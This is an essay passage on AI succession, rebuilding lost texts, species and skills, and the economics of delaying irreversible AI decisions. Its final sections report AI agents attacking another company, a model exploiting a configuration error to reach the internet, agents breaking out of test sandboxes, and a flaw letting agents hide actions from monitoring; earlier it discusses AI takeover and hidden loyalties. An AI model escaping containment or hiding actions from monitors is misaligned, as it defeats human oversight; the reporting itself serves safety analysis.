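The first argument for welcoming AIs as heirs is that they would descend from humanity. Chakrabarti calls them humanity's "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. They learn from human books, arguments and jokes, so some of human culture would continue in them. Ord's definition of humanity can include digital heirs, and people don't consider it a catastrophe when children replace their parents. If AIs have experiences, they might live longer and happier lives than people do, and treat weaker creatures better than people have treated farm animals. The philosopher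 Thomas Metzinger, whom Chakrabarti quotes, calls biological life an "ugly biological bootstrap-phase", which suggests that clinging to it might be a mistake.

Fairness could support the same conclusion. Bales imagines a society in which people live alongside AIs that have moral status and greatly outnumber them. It might then be just for the AIs to have most of the influence, as it is for any majority. But he adds that this wouldn't make it a good idea to create such a society.

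One serious objection is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could be like the one in Bostrom's example, wealthy but with nobody there to enjoy it. Chakrabarti cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who gives reasons to think that today's kind of computer might become far more intelligent than people without having any experiences. The letter argues that this uncertainty is a reason for delay. If AIs are not conscious, surviving humans might later create some that are, so even an AI that cared only about machine minds should wait.

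Descent from humanity does not guarantee that AIs would share human values either. A historian can know everything about Aztec religion without believing any of it, and an AI could likewise learn all of human ethics without adopting it. How AIs came to power would also be evidence of their values. AIs that took power by force, against their makers' intentions, would have shown little respect for the wishes of others. This evidence is not conclusive, since people who did terrible things have founded societies that later became decent, but it suggests that AIs inheriting the world with people's consent would be more likely to deserve it than AIs that seized it. A handover by consent would also not require anyone to die or lose their freedom, and later generations could still stop it if it went wrong.

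In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if AIs disempowered or killed everyone, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the very long term must therefore judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers will agree that it would be. He is arguing against sceptics who are confident of this but insist that nobody can tell whether a future led by the United States would be better or worse than one led by China. They could reply that all human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble a future run by AIs. MacAskill answers that futures under human direction could still differ enormously in value.

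### What else might take humanity's place

Successors other than AIs could also replace humanity. Another species might rebuild civilisation, which MacAskill thinks is more than 50% likely if most other mammals survive. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were exactly 50%, the chance that nobody ever replaces humanity would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if the region were certain to stay empty.

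The result changes if the replacements are better or worse. Let human civilisation be worth 1 and a replacement be worth r. The long-run loss from extinction is then

1 − 0.75r.

If r is 0.5, the loss is about 0.63. If r is more than about 1.33, the loss becomes a gain, so the case for preventing extinction depends partly on the belief that other civilisations would not be much better than this one.

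An AI takeover would probably prevent both kinds of replacement. AIs that used up the Earth's resources would prevent another species from evolving to replace humans, and aliens would find the region occupied. The long-run loss is then 1 − a, where a is the value of the AI civilisation. If AIs built something half as good as people would have, the loss would be 0.5, which is less than the 0.63 lost if humans went extinct and their replacements were equally good. If the AIs built something worthless, the loss would be 1. On these assumptions, a takeover by AIs with empty lives and pointless goals would be worse for the distant future than a pandemic that killed every human but spared the other mammals. If the AIs destroyed life on Earth and then broke down, aliens would be the only possible replacement.

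## What can be rebuilt from records and stored material

In a letter, Chakrabarti asks an AI that destroys humanity to at least keep the technical ability to restore the Earth. Bringing back a particular thing requires a sufficient record of it, the means to use that record, and someone with the power and the wish to do so. The record can be a text, a recording, or physical material such as a seed or a frozen cell.

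Reviving a text or language from records takes surviving material, the knowledge to understand it, and people who want to use it. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, but only seven survive complete. Scholars can read his Greek and want to read the other plays, but they have no complete copies. They also want to read the surviving clay tablets in Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but don't know the language. Latin has grammars, dictionaries and teachers, so families could learn to speak it at home, but hardly any want to.

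### Seeds from Svalbard

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept about 141,000 seed samples near Aleppo in Syria, including wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas. ICARDA says it sent copies of 116,476 of them between 2008 and 2014 to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store in the permafrost of a Norwegian Arctic island. Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard* adds that another 13,939 went to Turkey's national genebank. If these counts are comparable, roughly 10,000 samples had no copy in either place.

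After the war forced the staff out of Aleppo, ICARDA reported that the seeds there were still safely in storage, but that nobody could grow new seed from them or send them to plant breeders. Stored seeds slowly die even when frozen, so a collection that nobody can replant will eventually be lost.

In September 2015 ICARDA became the first depositor to withdraw seeds from the vault. About 38,000 samples went to Lebanon and Morocco, where staff sowed them that November. They harvested new seed in 2016 and returned more than 20,000 fresh samples in 2017, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. ICARDA withdrew about 54,000 more that year and the last 24,049 in 2019. By mid-October 2019 it had sent 71,229 regrown samples back to Svalbard. Botany One's *Syrian seed rescue a triumph of international cooperation* (2020) says that breeders and researchers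 could use more than 83,000 samples by the end of 2019.

The seeds from ICARDA's first two withdrawals germinated well, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). ICARDA also had experienced staff, two countries willing to host them, and donors. The shipments were cheap, although the years of planting and harvesting cost far more. Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017) puts its contributions to the shipments at just over $75,000.

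Most of this help came from outside Syria, and no outside help would be available after a worldwide collapse. The permafrost would keep the seeds frozen for a long time without electricity, but survivors would have to know about the vault and be able to sail to it. Some of the crops might also no longer suit their fields. *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* describes gene banks as snapshots in time, because nature outside them continues to evolve. A barley variety from 2010 might have no resistance to a fungus that appeared in 2200.

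### Archives and their readers

A written record is useful only if someone can read it, and long-lasting media differ greatly in how hard they are to read.

| Medium | Expected lifetime | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | About 5 years in use | A compatible computer and knowledge of the file formats |
| Magnetic tape | About 30 years | The right kind of tape drive, and software |
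| Acid-free paper | Several centuries | The language and script |
| Archival microfilm | About 500 years | The language, script and a strong lens |
| Film printed with digital code | 500 to 1,000 years | A scanner, a computer and a way to decode the patterns |
| Etched nickel disk | 2,000 to 10,000 years | A microscope and one of the languages on it |
| Glass marked by laser | 10,000 years or more | A specialised microscope, a computer and decoding software |
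| Fired clay | About 5,000 years so far | The language and script |

Most of the longer lifetime figures are projections. Engineers typically heat a sample to speed up its decay, then calculate how long it would last at normal temperatures. Clay tablets from Mesopotamia have actually survived for 5,000 years, though a tablet holds very little text.

In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in a disused mine on Svalbard. People can read the guide stored with it without a computer, but they would need to build one before they could run any of the code. The Rosetta Disk, made by the Long Now Foundation, can be read with magnification and no computer. It holds about 13,000 microscopic pages on some 1,500 languages. The writing around its edge starts at a size people can read with the naked eye and gradually shrinks, which is a hint to look more closely.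 The disk gives the same passages in many languages, so someone who knew one of those languages could begin to work out others.

The last known inscription in Egyptian hieroglyphs dates from AD 394, and for about 1,400 years afterward nobody could read the script. Jean-François Champollion deciphered it in the 1820s with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Greek, and of Coptic, a later form of Egyptian that survived in church services.

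### What written instructions leave out

People who can read instructions may still be unable to follow them. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Experts do many things without noticing, so they leave them out when they write. Someone learning from a book also has no teacher to correct misunderstandings.

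Records sometimes omit essential details because even the experts didn't know they mattered. American engineers made a secret material code-named Fogbank for nuclear warheads until the late 1980s. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, most of the original staff had left and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product did not work properly. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the old ingredients had been essential, which the original workers had never known, and that modern purification was removing it.

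Much industrial knowledge is also spread across many people. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez said that no single person knows how to run a power grid, though some of the manuals would survive. Her work on recovery from collapse relies partly on surviving manuals, which would be far more useful to a few surviving engineers than to those engineers' great-grandchildren.

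### Two revived languages

The revival of Hebrew is the most successful of any language in history, but it started with unusual advantages. Hebrew had stopped being anyone's mother tongue by about the third century, yet Jews continued to pray, study and write in it, and by the nineteenth century some were writing novels. Its revivers mainly had to restore everyday speech. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, coined many new words and raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools then taught it to thousands of children, and immigrants from different countries needed a common language. By the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language.

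Revived Hebrew differs somewhat from the ancient language. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that modern Hebrew is a hybrid, and that much of its pronunciation and sentence structure comes from Yiddish and the other languages its first speakers grew up with. Other linguists think he exaggerates, but few would say that ancient Hebrew came back unchanged.

Wampanoag, a Native American language of Massachusetts, had no fluent speakers left by the end of the nineteenth century. Its written record was unusually good, and included a Bible translation from 1663 and letters, wills and land deeds written by Wampanoag people. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began a revival project in 1993 and studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and her colleagues took grammar and vocabulary from the documents and used related languages to work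 out pronunciation and missing words. Her daughter became the first native speaker in more than a century.

Bibles and land deeds contain little about how parents teased their children or which words sounded rude. The new speakers had to fill in these things themselves, and nobody can check how well a Wampanoag speaker from 1700 would understand them. This may not matter much if the aim is for Wampanoag families to have their own language again, but it leaves gaps for a historian who wants to know how people talked in 1700.

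### The dire wolf claim

Biologists also use living relatives to fill gaps in the record of an extinct species. On 7 April 2025 the biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences presented three pups and announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out in the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from two fossils, a skull about 72,000 years old and a much younger tooth, and compared it with the DNA of living relatives. They then edited grey wolf cells at 20 sites in 14 genes, cloned the cells, and implanted the embryos in domestic dogs.

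The edits mainly affected size, coat, and the shape of the skull, ears and face. Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?* reports that 15 of them introduced dire wolf variants. The other five did not come from the dire wolf. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* explains that one dire wolf gene for a pale coat can cause blindness and deafness in grey wolves, so the scientists produced the white coat in a way found in domestic dogs.

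Many biologists replied that the pups were grey wolves. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes a palaeogeneticist who points out that even if the two species share 99.5% of their DNA, about 12.2 million differences remain. Fifteen edits cover roughly one in 800,000 of these, though many of the differences may have no effect on the animal, so the count is not decisive. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the main international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, raises a more serious objection. Its *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) finds no evidence that the pups look like dire wolves or even differ visibly from grey wolves. Jacquelyn Gill, a palaeoecologist, told Scientific American that some of what dire wolves did was cultural, passed from one generation to the next; no living animal could teach it to the pups.

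The two sides hardly disagree about what the scientists edited. Colossal answers that biologists have no single definition of a species. It uses one based on appearance and calls the result "functional de-extinction". It also cites guidelines from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which accept functional equivalents of extinct species in place of exact copies. The canid specialists applied the same guidelines and concluded that the pups do not qualify even as stand-ins. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described the pups as "grey wolves with 20 edits", but the company then repeated that it had brought back the dire wolf.

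Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, make the disagreement clearer by asking whether someone claims to have restored a line of descent, the species' former genetic diversity, its traits, its role in an ecosystem, or the whole community of plants and animals it lived among. Colossal can claim to have restored some traits at most, because the pups descend from grey wolves and live on a private reserve. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports the birth of two more pups. All five carry XY chromosomes and come from two grey wolves, whereas a healthy breeding population would ideally start from about 50.

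Frozen living cells are a much better record than DNA from fossils. In 2003 scientists used such cells to clone the last Pyrenean ibex, a type of wild goat that had died out three years earlier. The kid descended from the real population, but it died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even if it had lived, it would have had no mate of its own kind, because all the stored cells came from one female.

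Where only damaged DNA survives, some of the difficulty may come from how scientists piece it together. In *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the Christmas Island rat, which died out around 1900. They matched its DNA fragments to the genome of the living black rat and found that 3.44% of that genome had no match. They then repeated the exercise with simulated DNA from another living species, the brown rat. Even with plentiful, undamaged DNA, about 4% of the black rat genome remained uncovered, because a relative's genome is an imperfect guide for assembling DNA even when no information is missing.

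### Preserved brains

Some people hope that a person could one day be restored from a preserved brain. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, into a glass-like state without ice and stored them for up to seven days. After rewarming, the nerve cells fired again, and connections between them could still grow stronger with use, which neuroscientists think is part of how brains learn. The researchers also report short-term recovery in hippocampal tissue after cooling the whole brain. They did not revive a mouse or test whether any memory survived.

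Other methods preserve the brain's structure without keeping it alive. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) soaked chemically fixed human brains in a protective solution, which took about nine months to spread fully through them. Ice damaged the dog brain samples in their first test, but a slower procedure preserved fine structure well.

Nobody knows whether a brain's preserved structure is enough to recover its memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists how likely an ideally preserved brain was to contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Only about 7% to 12% of those invited responded, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation that promotes preservation.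 Decoding a few memories would also fall far short of bringing back a person, and philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect reconstruction would be the same person or a new one with the same memories.

### Whether a restored thing has the value of the original

Philosophers have debated a similar question about landscapes. In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot considers a mining company that wants to dig up sand dunes and promises to restore them afterwards. He argues that something valuable would be lost even if no ecologist could tell the restored dunes from the originals. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is worth less than the original because people value a painting partly for who painted it and when. Similarly, he thinks, people value wild places partly because natural processes formed them without human design. He also gives the example of someone who treasures a beautiful carving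 but feels differently after learning that it is made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose.

Elliot argues that a promise to restore a place does not fully make up for destroying it, but he does not claim that restored land is worthless.

Eric Katz goes further in *The Big Lie* (1992). He argues that a restored landscape is an artefact because people design it for their own purposes, whereas nature has no designer or purpose. He concludes that restoration, however well intended, is another way for people to dominate nature. His objection is to the landscape having a maker at all, rather than to forgery, since a genuine Vermeer is also an artefact. He still thinks an oil company should clean up its spills, as long as nobody pretends the result is the original.

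Andrew Light replies that Elliot's argument works best against companies that use restoration as an excuse for new damage. Most restorers, he says, repair damage that others have already done, which is more like cleaning and mending an old painting than forging one. Light also values restoration because people who spend their weekends replanting a prairie come to know and care about it. Steven Vogel questions Katz's sharp distinction between artefacts and nature, because whatever people make soon escapes their control. A restored wetland, for example, will fill with insects and birds that nobody chose.

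These replies are persuasive against Katz, especially for land that people left alone centuries ago, but they don't fully answer Elliot. A forest can clean water and shelter birds whoever planted it, but nobody can restore its continuous history once that has been broken. How much that matters depends on the case. ICARDA's regrown wheat descends directly from the old wheat, which farmers had bred themselves, and hardly anyone would call it a fake. The Wampanoag language was always a human creation, and descendants of its speakers are reviving it. The objection is strongest against Colossal's pups, which don't have the dire wolf's ancestry or, as far as anyone has shown, its way of life.

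### What more capable AI could and could not change

AI has already made it possible to read one record that seemed beyond use. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal, and they crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. In 2023, contestants in a public competition trained machine-learning systems to detect ink in X-ray scans of a scroll that was still rolled up, and recovered more than 2,000 characters of Greek. Information that nobody can read yet may therefore still be recoverable.

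More capable AI might find better ways to assemble the rat's DNA, or to make thousands of gene edits at once, which Shapiro says her team can't do. It might also watch an apprentice through a camera and correct her mistakes, which would make up for much of what books leave out. If nobody had recorded a technique, the AI could look for a working method by experiment. This works for lasers and warhead materials because anyone can test whether they function, and the new method needn't match the old one. An AI could also write an excellent tragedy in the style of Sophocles, but only surviving evidence could show whether it matched one of his lost plays.

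Information theory states this limit exactly. Let X be the original, Y all the surviving evidence that bears on it, and Z a reconstruction that depends on X only through Y. Let I measure how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

A reconstruction cannot contain more information about the original than the surviving evidence does, however clever the method. Suppose a damaged inscription has lost 20 words and the evidence leaves two equally likely candidates for each. The chance of getting every word right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, even for a superintelligence. If an AI noticed patterns in other inscriptions that made one candidate 90% likely in each gap, the chance would rise to about 12%, but only because the AI made better use of evidence that had already survived.

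AI may also make it harder to tell evidence from prediction. Colossal says it used machine learning to fill gaps in the dire wolf's DNA by comparing the fragments with living relatives. Such predictions will tend to make the extinct animal look more like its relatives than it was. Unless someone marks the predicted parts, later readers could mistake them for part of the original.

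## How to keep choices reversible before the outcome is known

Later generations cannot recover information that nobody kept, however capable their AI systems are, so people can guard against some losses only in advance. But people often have to decide whether to take an irreversible step before they know if it would do good or harm. Economists showed in 1974 that waiting in such cases can be worth more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would show.

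### What waiting is worth

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and goes ahead if the total is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that could be developed but never restored. They showed that this method undervalues preserving it if planners may later learn more about what it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

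The OECD describes quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of what someone learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, cannot undo the step, and could learn more before taking it.

Suppose a government is considering whether to hand its economic planning to AI systems on terms that no later government could reverse. With invented numbers, there is a 60% chance that the result is worth +100 and a 40% chance that it is worth −100. Acting now is worth

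0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

Waiting a few years costs 10. If the government learns nothing in that time, it faces the same choice as before, and waiting is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If it learns which result to expect, it goes ahead only in the good case, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

Being able to refuse after learning the answer is worth 40, so acting now is better only if waiting would lose more than 40. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for a firm building a factory. The firm should invest only when deferring the project costs more than it can expect to gain by waiting for information.

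This conclusion holds even if the government isn't risk-averse, because 20 and 50 are plain averages, but it depends on the step being irreversible. If the government could try the systems now and withdraw at a loss of 10 when things went badly, trying them would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than waiting. A dependable way to reverse a decision can therefore be better than a delay.

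The 1974 result applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices. Economists later found that it does not always hold when people can choose how much to do, as when a ministry can start by handing a tenth of its planning to AI.

### When waiting does not help

In the example, the government learned the answer for certain, nobody else acted while it waited, and the delay did no lasting harm. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

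| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Waiting beats acting now if |
|---|---|---|
| What the government learns is right with probability q | 100q − 50 | q is above 70% |
| A rival takes the same step first, with probability r | 50 − 40r | r is below 75% |
| With probability s, a disaster worth −100 ends the chance to act, and acting at once would have prevented it | 50 − 160s | s is below about 19% |

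Several moderate problems together can remove almost all the advantage of waiting. If q is 90%, r is 40% and s is 5%, waiting is worth about 21, barely more than acting at once. Any one of these changes alone would leave waiting worth at least 34.

A delay may teach people nothing if it comes at the wrong time. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That can hold for a forest, which botanists can study without felling it, but researchers learn much of what they know about AI from the systems themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this is why a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he says studying the dangers of later models in them would have been like studying human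 psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

One problem with Amodei's argument is that at every stage a developer can say that the most dangerous behaviour will appear only in the next model, and that researchers have to build that model to study the behaviour. People also disagree about how much time would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

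The table's figure for rivals assumes the result is the same whoever takes the step. If the rival is more careless and has only an even chance of a good result, waiting is better only when r is below 50%. But r may depend on what the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. They train on the output of American models and copy methods that have already worked, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The analysis concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead. That conclusion depends on how fast Chinese companies could advance without American work to follow, which nobody has been able to observe.

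Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, more people will die this way with every year of delay. A delay might also give a dictator time to make his rule permanent. The galaxies that drift out of reach during a delay are a smaller concern, because they are a negligible fraction of the total.

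### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a very long wait called the long reflection. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes it as a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and people debate what a flourishing society would be like. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first secure its survival, then reflect before doing anything that would settle the long-term future.

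The proposal need not stop ordinary progress. People could cure diseases, build cities and change their governments during the period of reflection, as long as they avoided the few irreversible steps, such as claiming other star systems or fixing the values of a superintelligent AI. Everyone capable of such a step would have to accept this limit and keep to it, perhaps for centuries. If a single country broke the agreement, it might claim most of the stars before the others had finished deliberating.

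Ord and MacAskill don't specify how their proposed long reflection would be enforced. It would need either a commitment so widespread that nobody wanted to break it or an authority strong enough to stop anyone who tried. Hanson's objection to central power applies to that authority, since it could freeze whatever values it favoured. The authority would also decide when the reflection was over. Officials whose jobs and power depended on the reflection would have a reason never to end it, and a faction that controlled the authority could end it as soon as its own side was winning.

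It is also unclear how much people would learn. Philosophers have argued about the good life for more than two thousand years without agreeing, and more time might only produce more theories. But many serious thinkers once defended slavery, and almost nobody does now. This is evidence that moral views can improve, although the change took rebellions, political campaigns and a civil war as well as argument, whereas the long reflection is supposed to be peaceful.

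### A waystation with many exits

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. Viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He thinks people can identify conditions that would help a society whatever it later decided to aim for, just as lost hikers can climb to where they can see the land. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low risk of catastrophe. *Why viatopia is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier description of viatopia in which many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions reflectively.

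MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia, which earlier generations did badly despite their confidence, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Karl Popper recommended the second approach, which he called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks it is inadequate when many enormous problems arrive together, because it gives no way to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down for safety. His own list does not settle that choice either, because it includes both reasons for speed (wealth and scientific knowledge) and reasons for delay (low risk and open options), and he does not say how to weigh them.

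Creating a viatopia would take many separate decisions by legislatures, companies and courts, because no single treaty could do it. That makes it easier to start than the long reflection but harder to enforce. Nobody could confirm that a society was on track for a near-best future without knowing something about that future. In practice, people would have to check the items on the list without being sure that the list was right.

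MacAskill wants the arrangement to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but that stability could make it permanent. AI systems that protected open debate forever would raise the same problem as an AGI that protected elections, because people who disagreed with how the systems applied the rule might have no way to change it. A society could also become so comfortable with the arrangement that it never moved on from it.

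### Keeping control of AI divided

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists more specific measures. He warns that nobody has examined them deeply, and he expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

Several of the measures are meant to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, after which nobody else could reverse anything. A leader might have AI systems loyal only to him, or an engineer might give AI systems a hidden loyalty that tests don't detect. A company might have sole access to tools for planning, hacking or designing weapons. MacAskill suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. Information security should limit what even senior executives can do.

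One country could adopt most of these measures without waiting for others. Enforcement would depend on testing and on people inside companies and armies noticing something wrong, but tests might miss hidden loyalties. Obedience to the law could also backfire. If a party won an election, packed the courts and then legally banned its rivals, law-abiding AI police would enforce the ban, whereas human police have sometimes refused such orders.

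MacAskill also proposes building superintelligence through an international project, so that no single country controls it. He acknowledges that a single successful project could become something like a world government. The rules its founders chose for its governing board might then matter more than any national constitution, even if the founders wrote those rules in a hurry to solve an engineering problem.

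### Laws that end unless someone renews them

Another way to keep a decision open is to give it an end date. MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions for AI to lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. If AI greatly sped up events, the period could instead depend on how much computation had been done. He thinks end dates would suit decisions people do not yet know how to make well, such as which rights to give AI systems.

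Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison objected that people would respect a government less if it had a fixed end date, and that each expiry would make property rights uncertain. The United States did not adopt Jefferson's rule.

A more modest version helped create Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and after five years its members started negotiating permanent terms, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat is a useful precedent for an AI treaty, since countries that are behind in AI will be reluctant to accept permanent terms while they are weak. But satellites were much less dangerous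 than AI, and no member could have used nine years of interim arrangements to become militarily unbeatable.

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency power when the person who holds the power can also renew it. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. An expiry date is a stronger limit if each renewal needs a vote by a legislature that is free to refuse, and stronger still if officials and soldiers would stop obeying when the date passed. If AI systems did the work of those officials, somebody would have to make sure beforehand that the systems would stop obeying too.

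An expiry date on a treaty has its own dangers. Countries might prepare to race as the date approached, and a ban on a dangerous kind of AI could lapse when it was most needed. A temporary treaty could also become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them consider it a success, but its distinction between five recognised nuclear powers and all other countries now has no end date. An AI treaty that named the countries allowed to build the most capable systems could also end up making that distinction permanent.

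### Delaying claims on space

MacAskill argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could make it permanent, without attacking anyone, by taking resources elsewhere in the solar system. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. He therefore wants governments to delay large-scale mining and settlement in space. They could ban it, require international approval for each claim, or agree on limits that begin only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. New space laws could also make travel to other stars conditional on an international agreement.

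Every power able to launch large missions would need to accept the limits. The United States matters most, and its current policy is very permissive towards companies that extract resources. MacAskill observes that governments do not discuss the question seriously, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That should make a promise easy to give now, because governments would not be giving up anything they expect to have. For the same reason, a government might abandon the promise as soon as the resources became valuable.

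Other countries can see a rocket launch, so a violation near the Earth would be hard to hide. But nobody could be confident of catching a small, very fast spacecraft on its way to another star, so an effective ban would have to stop it before it left. A country that could stop everyone else's launches would be well placed to keep space for itself. If the delay had a fixed end, whoever had the strongest launch industry on that day would take the most. If it had no fixed end, it could keep later generations out of space, even though it was meant to give them a fair share.

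### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

All these arrangements depend on decisions by living people, who may prefer to use up an option rather than preserve it. Some countries have therefore appointed officials to speak for later generations. In Wales, a commissioner established by a 2015 law reviews public bodies' decisions and makes recommendations, but has no veto. Israel's parliament set up a similar office in 2001 that could in practice delay bills by asking for time to assess them. Members of parliament let it lapse after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then merged the post into its general ombudsman's office a few years later. These cases suggest that such offices are easy to remove or weaken once they inconvenience a government, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

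In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. They promised to take the interests of later generations into account and to review progress at the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration is not legally binding. A government that ignored it would risk criticism from other governments, but many of them would probably be ignoring it too. Campaigners can quote the declaration, and it might lead to stronger national laws, but it does not by itself prevent any irreversible decision about AI.

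Giving the representative more power would bring back the problem that the unborn cannot contradict anyone who claims to speak for them. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain was using up its coal. A commissioner with a veto might have rationed coal for the sake of people in the twentieth century, who turned out to have oil as well. A veto limited to steps that later people could not reverse would be easier to justify, because it requires fewer guesses about what they will want. But if that veto were permanent, later generations would still have an official they had not chosen and perhaps could not dismiss.

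### Pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and political means to use that option.

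OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn were short. Axios reported in August that the company had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

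The September pause is a small example of waiting and learning. OpenAI tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engineers then repaired the flaws. The test revealed less about why the models try to escape, and 11 days would hardly be enough time to find out.

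Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

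Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI can easily reverse this decision by releasing the model later. But holding back a release does not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one. ChinaTalk likewise says that delaying releases can give time for tests without slowing the growth of what AI can do.

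### Anthropic's pledge and the call to slow down

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the logic of the example, in which waiting is worth less when a rival is likely to act. It also shows that a company's promise is weak when the company can rewrite it. The new condition could defeat the purpose of the pledge, because the race is closest when no one has a significant lead.

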